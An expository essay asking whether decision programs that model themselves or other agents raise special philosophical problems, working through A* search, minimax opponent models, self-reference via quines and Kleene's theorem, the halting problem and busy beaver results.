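# Understanding decision algorithms from outside: do programs that model themselves or other agents pose a special philosophical problem?

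## What is the dispute about understanding decision programs from outside?

A decision algorithm is a procedure that takes a description of a situation and returns an action. Examples include a phone's route planner, a chess engine, and the few lines of code that switch a boiler on when a room gets cold. Engineers write, test and repair these procedures from outside, as they would a payroll system. Some writers on free will and on decision theory (the study of what makes a choice a good one) suspect that studying them this way misses something. A program that weighs several actions and returns one of them seems to have had alternatives, yet its code and input settle the result before it starts. The problem looks harder when the program reasons about its own code, or about other programs that reason about it in turn.

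A short exchange on LessWrong, a discussion site with many posts on decision theory, contains both the suspicion that programs that model themselves or other agents pose a special philosophical problem and a dismissal of it. In April 2020 Gordon Seidoh Worley posted a question there titled "What is the subjective experience of free will for agents?". The post is listed on LessWrong's *Free Will* page, according to which the site generally regards the problem of free will as completely dissolved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, dissolved it by treating "could" as a label that a planning algorithm puts on actions while it is still deciding. Worley admired this account but thought it incomplete, because it described deciding from the position of the algorithm that decides. Worley wanted to know how anybody else should talk about a decision, and whether an observer can still speak of alternatives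 once the decision is over.

One commenter wondered whether Worley was asking how Omega, the near-perfect predictor in many decision-theory puzzles, would describe the process. If so, the commenter thought the answer was easy, because it would be like watching an open-source program run. The example was steepest descent, a method for finding low ground by always stepping in the direction in which the ground falls fastest. Suppose the height of the ground at position *x* is *x*², so the slope is 2*x*, and each step moves the program downhill by a quarter of the slope. An observer can work out by hand that a program starting at 4 moves to 2, then 1, then ½, and is at 4/2ⁿ after *n* steps.

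Worley more or less accepted the comparison and added three requirements. The description should not have to keep appealing to subjective experience to say what a decision is. It should not presuppose that the observer knows in advance what the program will do, which would take "hypercomputation", or computing power beyond that of any ordinary computer. And it should not depend on constantly modelling what Omega is uncertain about. Worley conceded that this might be too much to ask, but found it annoying that "choice" made sense only relative to what somebody knew at a particular time.

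Another commenter could not make sense of these objections and saw no deep philosophical issues. The commenter argued that we normally look at decision algorithms from outside, and gave the example of A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths.

The two sides were partly answering different questions, and the pencil exercise shows where they differ. An observer can describe the first step, from 4 to 2, without mentioning experience or relying on foreknowledge, so Worley's first two requirements are easy to meet. The third is a problem for the commenter's remark that the observer sees the program pick one of several possible paths. A step of the same size in the other direction would have ended at 6, and the program never reaches 6 in the run. Anyone who calls that step possible has to explain what "possible" means, and the most obvious explanation refers to someone's ignorance, either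 the program's before it has worked out the slope or Omega's before Omega has looked. Worley hoped for an explanation that refers to neither. The commenters were instead offering a complete account of what the program does, and it is fair to ask whether anything is left to explain after that.

### Programs, choices and points of view

The argument depends on a few words that people use loosely in everyday speech. A program is a finite list of instructions that a computer can carry out, such as "add 2 to the input and print the result". A program is deterministic if the same input always leads to the same output. The example program is deterministic because it prints 7 whenever the input is 5. The definition also fits programs that draw random numbers, if an observer counts those numbers as part of the input.

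*Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”*, which the pseudonymous writer DragonGod posted in 2022, defines "decision algorithm" slightly more fully, as an algorithm that takes in a history of observations and, if it halts, returns an action. The halting condition matters because a program can run forever and return nothing. The definition doesn't mention wanting, awareness or effort, and the boiler code satisfies it with a single line, "if the temperature is below 18 degrees, switch on".

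Some philosophers require more than that for "choice". Drawing on Daniel Dennett, List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that a system has the capacity for choice if there are good explanatory reasons to view it as an intentional agent that chooses between alternative possibilities. It doesn't matter whether the underlying algorithm is deterministic or whether anybody can predict it. The boiler code would probably fail this test, since "it wants the room to be warm" explains nothing that the one line of code leaves unexplained. The proposal partly meets Worley's aim, because outside observers can apply it without a report of experience or an ignorant predictor, but it still relies on "alternative possibilities", the term Worley had trouble with.

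A search algorithm is a more elaborate decision algorithm that generates candidate actions or paths, scores them and returns one of the best it found. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay about what training produces in neural networks, uses nearly the same definition, counting as search any process that evaluates a number of candidates before it returns the best one. For example, a route planner that knows three ways home might estimate 30 minutes for the motorway, 25 for the river road and 40 for the road through town, and return the river road. The two slower routes were options for this program in a plain sense, since it computed a time for each and compared them. The boiler code on a cold evening has no such record of the action it did not take, because "stay off" never occurs in its memory as a candidate with a score.

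An observer has the outside perspective on a program when she studies it without being that program and without the program reacting to her study. An engineer reading a printout of the route planner has this perspective. She loses it if she types her conclusions into the planner while it is running, because the planner can then react to them. The inside perspective is that of the program itself before it has computed its choice. Halfway through its work, for example, the planner has stored 30 for the motorway and 25 for the river road, but has not yet stored the third number.

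This definition leaves open whether being a route planner feels like anything. A participant in Worley's thread asked whether there was any good reason to think that an algorithm has an inner feel. Someone also objected that one can model subjective uncertainty objectively. The empty place in memory supports this objection, because the engineer can point to it, and the planner's lack of the third number is as public a fact as the 25. Worley could answer that this fact still holds only at a particular moment. A second later the place is full, and there is again no basis for talking about what the planner "might" return.

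### Three things that "understanding" can mean

An engineer who claims to understand the route planner may mean that she can predict which road it will return, given tonight's traffic. The crude way to do this is to run a copy, which gives the right answer but may take as long as the original.

She may mean instead that she can prove something about it. Suppose the planner deletes every closed road from its map before it compares routes. Then it never sends anyone down a closed road, whatever the traffic, and she can prove this by reading two or three lines of its code. A thousand successful test drives would not prove it, because they might have missed a case.

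Or she may mean that she can explain why the planner returned the river road. It did so because 25 was the smallest of the three numbers. If the road through town had taken 20 minutes, the planner would have returned that one instead. A log of every voltage in the processor would contain the causes in far more detail, but it would be a much worse explanation because a reader couldn't see the comparison of routes in it.

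Someone can have some of these abilities and completely lack others. For example, a simple chess program could work through every continuation of a position to the end of the game and then return a move that secures the best result it can force. Its rule explains every move it would make, and it is easy to prove that the program always wins from a winning position. But nobody can predict its first move by running it, because the opening position has far too many continuations for any computer to work through. Soares and Fallenstein, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, rely on the same difference between understanding a procedure and being able to run it when they ask what a good decision is. They look for a precise definition of a process that would identify the best available decision, and they remark that such a process could not run, though having the definition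 would show full understanding of the question.

The reverse case is much more common. A bank's program multiplies each of forty facts about an applicant by a constant, adds up the results and approves the loan if the total exceeds 100. A clerk with a calculator can predict every decision. But if the person who chose the constants has left and kept no notes, the clerk may not know why the applicant's postcode is multiplied by 3.7, and can explain a refusal only by repeating the calculation.

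*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, published in 2020 by the philosopher of science Kathleen Creel, draws a related distinction about computation in general. It separates knowledge of the algorithm, knowledge of how the code realises it, and knowledge of how the code ran on particular hardware and data. All three can matter for the route planner. Someone who knows that the algorithm picks the quickest road may not know that a slip in the code swaps two digits, and someone who knows the code may not know that the traffic feed was down last Tuesday. Creel draws the distinction so that scientists can aim for whichever kind of transparency their task requires. Her division concerns what the observer knows about, while prediction, proof and explanation are uses of that knowledge, so the two divisions can be combined. Under either one, the claim that decision programs are hard to understand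 from outside is too vague to assess unless it specifies the kind of understanding.

### What would make the problem special

The scientists Creel describes struggle to understand large computations, many of which make no decisions, so their difficulty alone doesn't show that decision programs pose a special philosophical obstacle. A planner with a million lines of code is hard to understand, but so is a payroll system of the same length, which doesn't choose between options. A difficulty is special to decision programs only if it arises because the program chooses, refers to itself or models other agents, and doesn't arise in an equally complex program that does none of these things.

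The three features should be treated separately, because a program can have any one of them without the others. The boiler code chooses, in the loose sense, but has no model of anything. A program that prints its own text refers to itself without choosing anything. A traffic simulator may predict what ten thousand drivers will do at a junction, though it has no journey of its own to plan. If self-reference makes a program harder to understand, that gives us no reason to think the boiler code is hard to understand.

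A dispute in the philosophy of science shows what each side would have to establish. In *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation* (2006), Callender and Cohen proposed that the way a scientific model represents its target is one case of representation in general. On their view, existing theories of representation apply to it directly, so some of the heated debates about scientific representation concern non-issues. Brandon Boesch replied in *There Is a Special Problem of Scientific Representation* (2017) by naming an ingredient, "licensing", the communal activities through which scientists establish something as a representation. He used the history of the Lotka–Volterra model, a pair of equations for the numbers of predators and prey, to argue that licensing is part of what makes the model represent anything. If he is right, any account of scientific representation that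 omits licensing is incomplete.

The commenter who cited A* takes a position similar to Callender and Cohen's. On this view, decision algorithms are algorithms, and computer science already has well-developed ways of analysing algorithms, so no further theory seems necessary. Anyone who disagrees has to follow Boesch's approach and identify a feature of decision programs that ordinary analysis leaves out.

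DragonGod's essay makes perhaps the boldest claim on that side, that what a decision algorithm will choose is in principle unknowable, both to the algorithm and to everyone else. DragonGod added on publication that the post did not reflect a view the author currently endorsed. A reader replied that the argument concerns the ability to answer questions about all algorithms at once, and that the answers are available for many particular algorithms. Even if the claim were true of every planner, it would not make planners special unless it were false of payroll systems.

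Several features of decision programs might meet that standard. A program can contain a description of its own code, and self-referential reasoning has often produced paradoxes. Some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no single program answers them correctly in every case, and "what will this one choose?" may be such a question. When two programs each base their action on a prediction of the other, it is unclear where either prediction could start. A program may also receive a prediction about itself and then do the opposite. If a deterministic program returns the river road, supposing that it returns the motorway on the same input contradicts logic, yet Soares and Fallenstein hold that a decision theory for embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about, needs such suppositions. Finally, a decider's own perspective may be hard to reconcile with the facts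 about its options. The philosophy paper *mystery agency* illustrates this puzzle with Jones, who is lost in the woods. What he ought to do seems to depend only on how things look to him, but he cannot consult the map on his phone if the battery is flat, whether or not he has noticed.

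## How is an ordinary search program analysed?

One way to defend the view that decision programs need no special philosophy is to analyse one. A*, the commenter's example in Worley's thread, is a good candidate because it chooses among alternatives, fits on half a page and has a literature that goes back almost sixty years. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) presented it as a way of finding the lowest-cost path through a graph, which is a set of points joined by links that each have a cost. At the time, mathematicians had methods that always found this path but gave little attention to how much computing they needed, while programmers had rules of thumb that saved computing but generally came with no guarantee of finding it. A* saves computing and still guarantees the lowest-cost path.

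### A* on a map with four places

The program works with a list of places that it has found a way to but has not yet explored, known as the frontier. For each place *n* on the list it stores the cost so far, g(n), which is the cost of the cheapest route to *n* that it has found up to now. It adds an estimate, h(n), of the cost still to come between *n* and the goal. The sum f(n) = g(n) + h(n) is the priority of *n*, and it estimates the cost of a whole journey through *n*. The program also stores a pointer to the place just before *n* on the best route so far. It then repeats these steps:

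1. Select the place on the frontier with the lowest f. If the goal ties with other places, select the goal.
2. If the selected place is the goal, stop, and follow the pointers back to the start to read off the route.
3. Otherwise expand the place: take it off the frontier, follow every road out of it, and work out the cost so far of each place at the other end. If that place is new, or the new cost is lower than the stored one, store the new cost and pointer and put the place on the frontier.

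The estimate h has to come from knowledge of the problem. For cities and roads, Hart, Nilsson and Raphael suggested the straight-line distance to the goal, because no road can be shorter than that.

Suppose a driver wants to get from S to G on a map with two other places, A and B. The roads are one-way and take 1 minute from S to A, 4 from S to B, 2 from A to B, 6 from A to G and 3 from B to G. The estimated remaining time is 5 minutes at S, 4 at A, 3 at B and 0 at G.

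At first only S is on the frontier. When the program expands S, it gives A a priority of 1 + 4 = 5 and B a priority of 4 + 3 = 7. It expands A next, since 5 is lower. The route to B through A takes only 3 minutes, so the program replaces B's cost of 4 with 3. It also reaches G for the first time, at a cost of 1 + 6 = 7. The program now has a complete route, but it doesn't stop, because B's priority of 6 is lower than G's priority of 7. It expands B next. The route to G through B takes 3 + 3 = 6 minutes, so the program replaces G's cost of 7 with 6. G now has the lowest priority, so the program selects it and stops. The pointers lead from G back through B and A to S.

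| Place just expanded | Entry for A | Entry for B | Entry for G |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 + 4 = 5, from S | 4 + 3 = 7, from S | none |
| A | off the frontier | 3 + 3 = 6, from A | 7 + 0 = 7, from A |
| B | off the frontier | off the frontier | 6 + 0 = 6, from B |

On this map, "the program considered driving from A straight to G" has a plain meaning. After expanding A, the program stores an entry for G with the number 7 and a pointer to A, and one step later it replaces that entry with a better one. An engineer can print both entries, and anyone can check them later.

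The printout also distinguishes cases that people would treat as the same in conversation. The program computed a total for the route S–A–G and then found a better one. The route S–B–G also takes 7 minutes, but the program never computed its total. By the time it followed the road from B to G, it had already replaced the direct road to B with the detour through A, so it considered only the first part of that route. The entries alone don't settle whether the program *could* have returned either of the slower routes.

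### Why the route is always a cheapest one

Anyone can check this answer by hand, since the map has only three routes from S to G, which take 7, 7 and 6 minutes. Researchers call h admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining time. With an admissible h, A* returns a fastest route on every map that has one, provided that each place has finitely many roads out and that every road takes at least some fixed positive time. The estimates on the small map are admissible, since none exceeds the corresponding true time of 6, 5, 3 or 0 minutes.

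Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved the claim by contradiction. Let C be the cost of a particular cheapest route. At any moment before the program stops, some place on this route is on the frontier with its correct cost so far. At the start, that place is S. Later, some places on the route have been expanded with the correct cost. When the program expanded the last of these along the route, it followed the next road and gave the next place its correct cost. That next place must still be on the frontier, because otherwise it would itself be the last one expanded with the correct cost.

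The priority of this frontier place is at most C, because its cost so far is correct and its estimate is no higher than the true remaining cost. Suppose the program is about to stop with a route that costs more than C. The estimate at the goal is 0, so the goal's priority is the cost of that route, which is above C. But the program always selects the place with the lowest priority, so it would have selected this frontier place instead. This happened on the small map after the program expanded A. It had a 7-minute route to G, but B, which lay on the cheapest route, had a priority of 6, so the program had to expand B first.

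The proof must also rule out a search that never ends. If every road takes at least a minute, any place more than C roads from the start has a priority above C, so the program never examines it. Only finitely many places are within C roads of the start, and the program can return to each of them only finitely many times.

The guarantee can fail if an estimate is too high. If the estimate at B is 5 instead of 3, then after the program expands A, B has a priority of 3 + 5 = 8 and G still has 7, so the program selects G and returns the 7-minute route. Even an estimate of 4 at B, one minute too high, causes the same mistake, because B and G tie at 7 and the program selects the goal in a tie. An estimate of 100 at S would not change the result, though, because S is alone on the frontier when the program selects it. Admissible estimates are therefore enough to guarantee a correct answer, but on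 some maps the program can find one without them.

Engineers may give up the guarantee on purpose. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael mention replacing the straight-line distance with the sum of the east–west and north–south distances, which is usually larger. The program then often expands fewer places and usually still finds the shortest road. Someone who knows the proof can see which step no longer holds after this change.

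### How much of the map the program must explore

The 1968 paper also argues that no rival with the same guarantee and the same information can expand fewer places than A*, apart from ties. The argument assumes that the estimates are consistent, meaning that h(n) ≤ c(n, m) + h(m) for every road from *n* to *m*, where c(n, m) is the cost of the road. The estimate therefore never falls along a road by more than the road's cost. At S the condition is 5 ≤ 1 + 4, which holds with equality. Consistent estimates are admissible, and with them the program never has to expand a place twice.

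"Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A*" (Dechter and Pearl, 1985) pointed out a gap in this argument. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael had reasoned that a rival that skips a place must have had extra information about it. But a rival may also draw better conclusions from roads it has already followed, or explore a part of the map that A* leaves alone. Dechter and Pearl repaired the result for consistent estimates. Any algorithm that finds a cheapest route whenever the estimates are admissible must, if they are also consistent, expand every place that A* is sure to expand, namely the places with a priority below C. For estimates that are admissible but not consistent, they proved that neither A* nor any other algorithm is best in this sense.

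Their proof changes the map at a point that the rival did not expand. For example, the map could also contain a village V, one minute from S, with an estimate of 4 and no road out. V's priority is 5, so A* expands it before selecting G. A rival that skips V saves a step and still returns the right route. If a 4½-minute road is then added from V to G, the estimates are still consistent, but the fastest journey now takes 5½ minutes. The rival never followed the roads out of V, so it has the same data as before and wrongly returns the 6-minute route.

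The rule for breaking ties affects how many places with a priority of exactly C the program expands, sometimes by a large amount. Fukunaga (2026), in *Expansion Counts under Standard A* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau*, describes a small grid on which one common rule expands 10 places and another expands 27. Flipping the grid along its diagonal swaps the two results. Fukunaga also restates a formula for the least possible work under consistent estimates, which is the number of places with a priority below C plus the smallest number of tied places on any cheapest route. On the map with S, A, B and G, the places counted are S and A, which both have a priority of 5, and B, which has a priority of exactly 6 and lies on the only cheapest route. The program expanded only those three places.

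The totals are often much larger in practice. *UPath* (2026), a paper about route planning on grids, describes how the usual estimates tend to lead A* into the areas around obstacles, where it expands many places before it finds the shortest path.

These results also limit what an outside observer can do. If she has only the program's estimates, and learns about roads only by following them from the start, she cannot be sure of the shortest route without exploring every place that A* must explore. She may find it faster if she knows something the program doesn't, such as all the roads that lead into G.

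### A program that models an opponent

In a board game, unlike in route planning, the result of a move depends on the other player's reply, so a game-playing program normally contains a rule for predicting replies. This makes it a simple agent-modelling program, meaning one whose computation includes a prediction of what another decision-maker will do.

The classic rule is minimax. Donkers, in a 2003 thesis on opponent models in computer games, traces it to work that John von Neumann published in 1928. Minimax applies to games such as chess, in which neither player has hidden information and one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the program can play L or R. After L, the opponent has two replies, worth 3 and 12 points to the program. After R, the two replies are worth 2 and 8. The program predicts that the opponent will choose whichever reply is worst for the program. L is therefore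 worth 3 and R is worth 2, so the program plays L.

The program can reach this decision without examining the 8. After going through the replies to L, it has a move worth 3. It then examines the 2, which shows that R is worth at most 2, because R is worth the smaller of its two replies. R cannot beat L, so the program skips the remaining reply. Programmers call this method alpha-beta pruning. It always finds a move as good as the one full minimax would find, because it skips a reply only when such a bound shows that the reply cannot change the result. A log of the run would contain the 3, the 12, the 2 and a note that R is worth at most 2, but nothing about the 8, although that reply was legal.

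How much the program saves depends on the order in which it examines the moves. If it begins with R, it has to examine all four replies. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, cite Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore's formula for the smallest number of final positions that any such search must examine. With *w* possible moves at every turn and an even number *d* of turns, the minimum is 2w^(d/2) − 1. For the little tree, where *w* and *d* are both 2, the minimum is 3. With 35 moves per turn, about average for chess, and eight turns, it is roughly 3 million positions out of more than 2 trillion. Plaat and colleagues warn against using the formula to predict a real program's performance, because real games don't offer the same number of moves in every position.

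To explain why the program played L, an analyst needs to know the opponent model in the code, but nothing about the actual opponent. In minimax, the model is that the opponent evaluates and searches positions exactly as the program does, which Donkers thinks is unlikely ever to be true except near the end of a game. Carmel and Markovitch (1994) observed in *The M* Algorithm* that the program therefore plays the same way against a novice as against an expert. To forecast how the game will go, the analyst also needs information about the real opponent.

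If the four numbers are right, L brings the program at least 3 points even if the opponent doesn't play as minimax predicts, and 12 if the opponent blunders. But the program may miss a better move. Against an opponent who would answer L with the reply worth 3 and R with the reply worth 8, R would be better by 5 points. A program with an accurate model of that opponent would play R. If the model is wrong and the opponent answers R with the reply worth 2, the program gets 2 points when L would have guaranteed at least 3. An article in ERCIM News, a European computing magazine, describes how a model that is wrong at even one point can lead to a wrong decision and eventually a lost game.

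A different opponent model also undermines the argument for skipping the 8, because the 8 makes R the better move against this opponent. Carmel and Markovitch (1996), in *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search*, generalised minimax to allow any opponent model. They found that pruning is impossible in the general case, but proved a condition under which a program can safely skip some branches. An analyst should therefore check which opponent model the code uses before applying the argument for alpha-beta pruning.

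Donkers illustrates the value of a good model with a game played with five matches. Two players take turns removing one, two or three matches, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first player can force a win by taking one match, because every reply leaves between one and three, and she can then take them all. Minimax therefore rates the second player's three replies as equally bad. But suppose the first player never takes three matches, and the second player's program contains this fact. The program then takes one match, which leaves three. The first player takes one or two, and the program takes the rest and wins. Taking two or three matches first would have lost. An outsider who knows the rules and this one habit can work all of this out on paper. If the first player does take three, the program loses, but no reply would have won against such a player.

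None of these calculations is circular, because each program contains a fixed rule for what the opponent does. It is less obvious that circularity is avoided when two programs read each other's code.

### Proving a property and predicting an output

The proof about A* covers every map that meets its conditions, including maps that nobody has drawn yet. Predicting which route the program will return on one particular map is much harder. If the road from A to B takes 4 minutes instead of 2, the analyst knows without any arithmetic that the program will return a fastest route, because the estimates are still admissible. But S–A–G and S–B–G now both take 7 minutes, and the detour through A and B takes 8, so the proof is compatible with two different outputs. To find out which one the program returns, she has to follow the run. Once the program has expanded A, there is a tie at 7 between B and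 G. The program prefers the goal, and the pointer at G leads back to A, so it returns S–A–G. With a million places on the map, she would in effect have to run a copy of the program.

This difference also exists for programs that don't choose. Proving that a sorting program always puts names into alphabetical order is fairly easy, but learning which name it puts 500th requires going through the list.

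General properties can also be hard to establish. *Solving Flood-It Puzzles* (2026) applies A* to a puzzle in which the player recolours regions of a board until the whole board has one colour. It proves that two estimates are admissible. A simple example shows that one is not consistent. The other was consistent on every board the researchers checked, but they don't know whether it always is. Plaat and colleagues ran into a different difficulty when they tried to compute the smallest search that would settle a position in chess, checkers or Othello. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so the work needed to examine one branch depends on which others the program has already examined, and the computation quickly becomes infeasible. Both are ordinary mathematical problems about short programs, unrelated to undecidability or the nature of choice.

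A* and minimax are also easy cases because their code is short enough to read in one sitting and the goal is written into it. In A*, step 2 tests whether the selected place is the goal, and the proof relies on that test and on the definition of h as an estimate of the remaining cost. In minimax, a programmer decided what the numbers at the ends of the tree stand for. These numbers are often estimates, because a chess program can rarely search to the end of the game. The guarantee of at least 3 points then depends on how accurate the estimates are. A trained neural network has no line of code that specifies its goal, and an observer may first have to find out whether it searches at all.

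## Does self-reference put a program beyond analysis?

Neither A* nor minimax has access to its own code, so the analysis so far has not dealt with self-reference, the feature people most readily associate with paradox. A self-referential program can read its own code or reason about a description of it. The standard proofs that some questions about programs are undecidable rely on self-referential programs, but they do not show that nobody can understand those programs.

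### How a program obtains its own code

A program can simply open the file that contains its text. It can also manage without the file, as these two lines in the programming language Python do:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

Running them prints exactly the same two lines. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. The first line stores a template under the name *s*. The second line prints the template with a quoted copy of it inserted at %r. In the template, \n starts a new line and %% produces a single percent sign. The program uses the template twice, as the pattern to print and as the material to insert. It can therefore print itself without containing a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another complete copy, and so on without end.

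Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, extends this trick from printing to every other use of a text. Let *f* be any computation that takes a program's text and some data. Then there is a program *e* that, given any data *x*, does exactly what *f* does when given the text of *e* and *x*. The construction has three steps:

1. Write a routine fill(*q*, *t*). It takes the text *q* of a program with two inputs and returns the text of a program with one input, namely *q* with its first input permanently set to *t*. This is only text editing.
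2. Write a program *q* that, given *t* and *x*, works out fill(*t*, *t*) and then carries out *f* on the resulting text and *x*.
3. Let *e* be fill(*q*, *q*).

Running *e* on *x* amounts to running *q* with *q*'s own text as the first input and *x* as the second. By step 2, *q* then computes fill(*q*, *q*), which is the text of *e*, and applies *f* to that text and *x*.

A programmer can write "obtain your own text" as a line in any program. A route planner could use that line to count its own characters, then return the motorway if the number is even and the river road if it is odd. This planner refers to itself in choosing a road, but an engineer can still analyse it. If she counts 412 characters, she can predict that it will return the motorway, explain why, and prove that it will do so every time it runs until somebody edits the code.

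### A program that contradicts its analyser

Self-reference causes more trouble when a program applies a prediction method to itself. Suppose somebody offers an analyser that takes the text of any program and always answers, correctly, either "stops" or "runs forever". By Kleene's theorem, a programmer can use it to write the following program, which we can call Contrary:

1. Obtain your own text.
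2. Run the analyser on it.
3. If the answer is "stops", go round an empty loop forever. If the answer is "runs forever", stop.

Either answer about Contrary is wrong, so the analyser doesn't exist. This is the usual modern proof that the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop, is undecidable. The result goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. The proof is a diagonal argument, meaning it builds a case that does the opposite of whatever a supposed general method predicts.

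Contrary stops looking mysterious once the analyser is a real program. Suppose the analyser is a crude one that runs the program under study for a million steps and answers "runs forever" if it has not stopped by then. Contrary contains this analyser. When the analyser runs a copy of Contrary, the copy starts the analyser again, and the copy cannot finish that million-step check within the million steps it is given. The analyser therefore answers "runs forever", and Contrary stops. An outsider can work this out on paper and correctly predict that Contrary stops, even though the analyser gets it wrong.

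A better analyser might never give a wrong answer but sometimes give none. It can't give an answer about Contrary, because either answer would be false, so Contrary waits at step 2 forever. An outsider who knows that the analyser never errs can therefore be certain that Contrary runs forever, although the analyser will never report it. She can conclude this because she has a premise that the analyser lacks, which is that its answers are reliable.

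The same method of proof applies to far more than halting. A semantic property of a program depends only on which output, if any, the program returns for each input, not on how its text is written. Henry Rice's theorem, from 1953, establishes that no single program can correctly decide, for all programs, which of them have a given semantic property, unless every program has it or none does.

To prove this, suppose that a decider for the property exists. Let *a* be a program that has the property and *b* a program that lacks it. Now consider a program that obtains its own text, runs the decider on it, and behaves exactly like *b* if the decider outputs "yes" and exactly like *a* if it outputs "no". The decider is wrong about this program in both cases. For example, if the property is "never returns the motorway", a "yes" from the decider makes the program return the motorway.

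Some questions about programs fall outside Rice's theorem. Whether a program's text contains the word "motorway" depends on how it is written, and a text search can answer that. Whether a program stops within a thousand steps on a given input is also not semantic in Rice's sense, because two programs can return the same outputs at different speeds. Running the program for a thousand steps answers this question.

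### What the theorems imply about a single program

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024), a paper on the ethics of artificial agents, concludes from the halting problem that no computer, and therefore no artificial agent, can tell what its own algorithms will produce without first running them. The steepest-descent program is a counterexample. After *n* steps from 4 it is at 4/2ⁿ, and a second program, or an extra line in the same one, can print that number without taking any of the steps. The paper adds that the important point is that a machine cannot determine in advance whether it will find a solution or search forever. But the proof about A* rules out an endless search on every map that meets its conditions, and a programmer could store that proof in the planner and have the planner check that tonight's map meets the conditions.

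The halting theorem establishes that for every analyser there is some program that it misjudges or leaves undecided. It is a mistake to infer that there is one program that every analyser misjudges. No such program exists. If one analyser always answers "stops" and another always answers "runs forever", one of the two is right about any given program.

A critic could fairly object that this reply is of little use to somebody who doesn't know which of the two answers is correct. To find out, she needs a proof or a completed run, and for some programs both may be hard to get. So undecidability allows for individual programs that nobody manages to analyze, however hard they try. But whether a particular program is one of these depends on that program, and the theorem doesn't settle it.

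A stronger objection concerns interpreters, which are programs that read the text of another program and carry it out. An interpreter is a single fixed program, yet no method can correctly determine for all inputs whether it stops, because its inputs include every program. The same would be true of a route planner that let users supply their own scoring code. Undecidability can therefore apply to a single program when the question covers every possible input. Even without a method that always answers "Does it stop on this input?", an engineer can read the interpreter's code and explain any particular run. She can also prove many general facts about it, for example that it never writes to the disk if it has no instruction for doing so.

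These distinctions also help with Gordon Seidoh Worley's demand for a description of decisions that doesn't presuppose "hypercomputation", meaning computing power beyond any ordinary computer's. An observer would need hypercomputation to determine, for every program, whether it halts. But she needs only an ordinary computer and enough time to learn what one program returns, if it returns anything.

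### Questions about the first T steps

The halting problem is decidable in principle for a real computer, because its memory is finite and it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. But one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, so nobody can wait for the repetition. A result about limited running times is more relevant in practice.

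Running a program for a billion steps always shows whether it stops within that time. Suppose an analyser could give the right answer for every program in at most half a billion steps. A variant of Contrary could then obtain its own text, run the analyser on it, and do the opposite. If the answer was "stops in time", the variant would loop until the billion steps were over. If the answer was "doesn't stop in time", it would stop at once, having used only a little more than half a billion steps. The analyser would be wrong either way, so an analyser that is always right must take nearly as long on some programs as running them would, provided its own text is short compared with a billion characters.

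Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns turned this idea into the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. It implies, for example, that there are yes-or-no problems that some machine can solve in about *n*³ steps on inputs of length *n* but that no machine can solve in *n*² steps. For some programs, therefore, an observer with ordinary computing power cannot predict the answer much sooner than the program produces it.

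This theorem, like the halting theorem, concerns the worst cases that a general method must handle. A loop that counts to a trillion and then stops takes at least a trillion steps to run, but a reader can tell within a few seconds how it will end. The limit also isn't specific to programs that make choices, because the problems used to prove it are artificial yes-or-no questions that a program can answer without weighing any options.

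### Five states and six

Some of the hardest programs to predict are tiny and have nothing to do with agency. Tibor Radó's busy beaver game, introduced in 1962, provides examples. It uses Turing machines, each of which has a tape of cells containing 0 or 1, a head that sits on one cell, and a small number of states. A table lists, for each combination of state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. A table for five states has ten entries, and the machine halts when it reaches a blank entry. The busy beaver value S(*n*) is the largest number of steps taken by any *n*-state machine that starts on a tape of zeros and eventually halts.

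No program can compute S(*n*) for every *n*. If one could, it would solve the halting problem for these machines, because any *n*-state machine still running after S(*n*) steps will never halt. Individual values can still be proved. Researchers had already established that S(1) = 1, S(2) = 6, S(3) = 21 and S(4) = 107 when *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) presented a proof that S(5) = 47,176,870.

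Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the winning machine in 1989, and a modern computer easily runs it to the end. The difficult part was showing that every other five-state machine either stops no later or never stops. The collaboration reduced about 16.7 trillion possible tables to 181,385,789 machines by filling in an entry only when a run reached it and by treating tables that differ only in the names of their states as one. It then ran the machines through a series of programs called deciders. Each decider settles the halting question for one large family of machines and leaves the rest undecided.

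Most of the deciders work by finding a set of situations that the machine can never leave. Steepest descent gives a simple example. Suppose that the program computes with exact fractions, starts at 4, halves its number at each step, and stops only when it reaches 0. It starts in the set of positive numbers and can never leave, because half of a positive number is always positive. Since 0 is not in that set, we can conclude that the program never stops, without running more than one step.

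Thirteen machines remained that no decider could settle, and each needed its own proof. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ chaotic steps. Another required a formal proof of almost 7,000 lines. In the spring of 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released the complete proof in the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. According to Blanchard and colleagues, a reader who trusts Coq needs to examine only the 121-line file that contains the theorem and the definitions it uses. The mathematician Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this value.

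The six-state case is still open. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page, mxdys's list of unresolved machines had 1,303 entries on October 30, 2026, or 608 if machines with equivalent behaviour count once. Whether Antihydra, the best-known unresolved machine, halts depends on a sequence that starts at 8. If a number *x* is even, the next number is 3*x*/2, and if it is odd, the next is (3*x* − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. An estimate that treats odd and even numbers like coin tosses gives it a chance of halting so small that the decimal begins with over 224 million zeros, but nobody has proved that it runs forever. The sequence's rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard problem.

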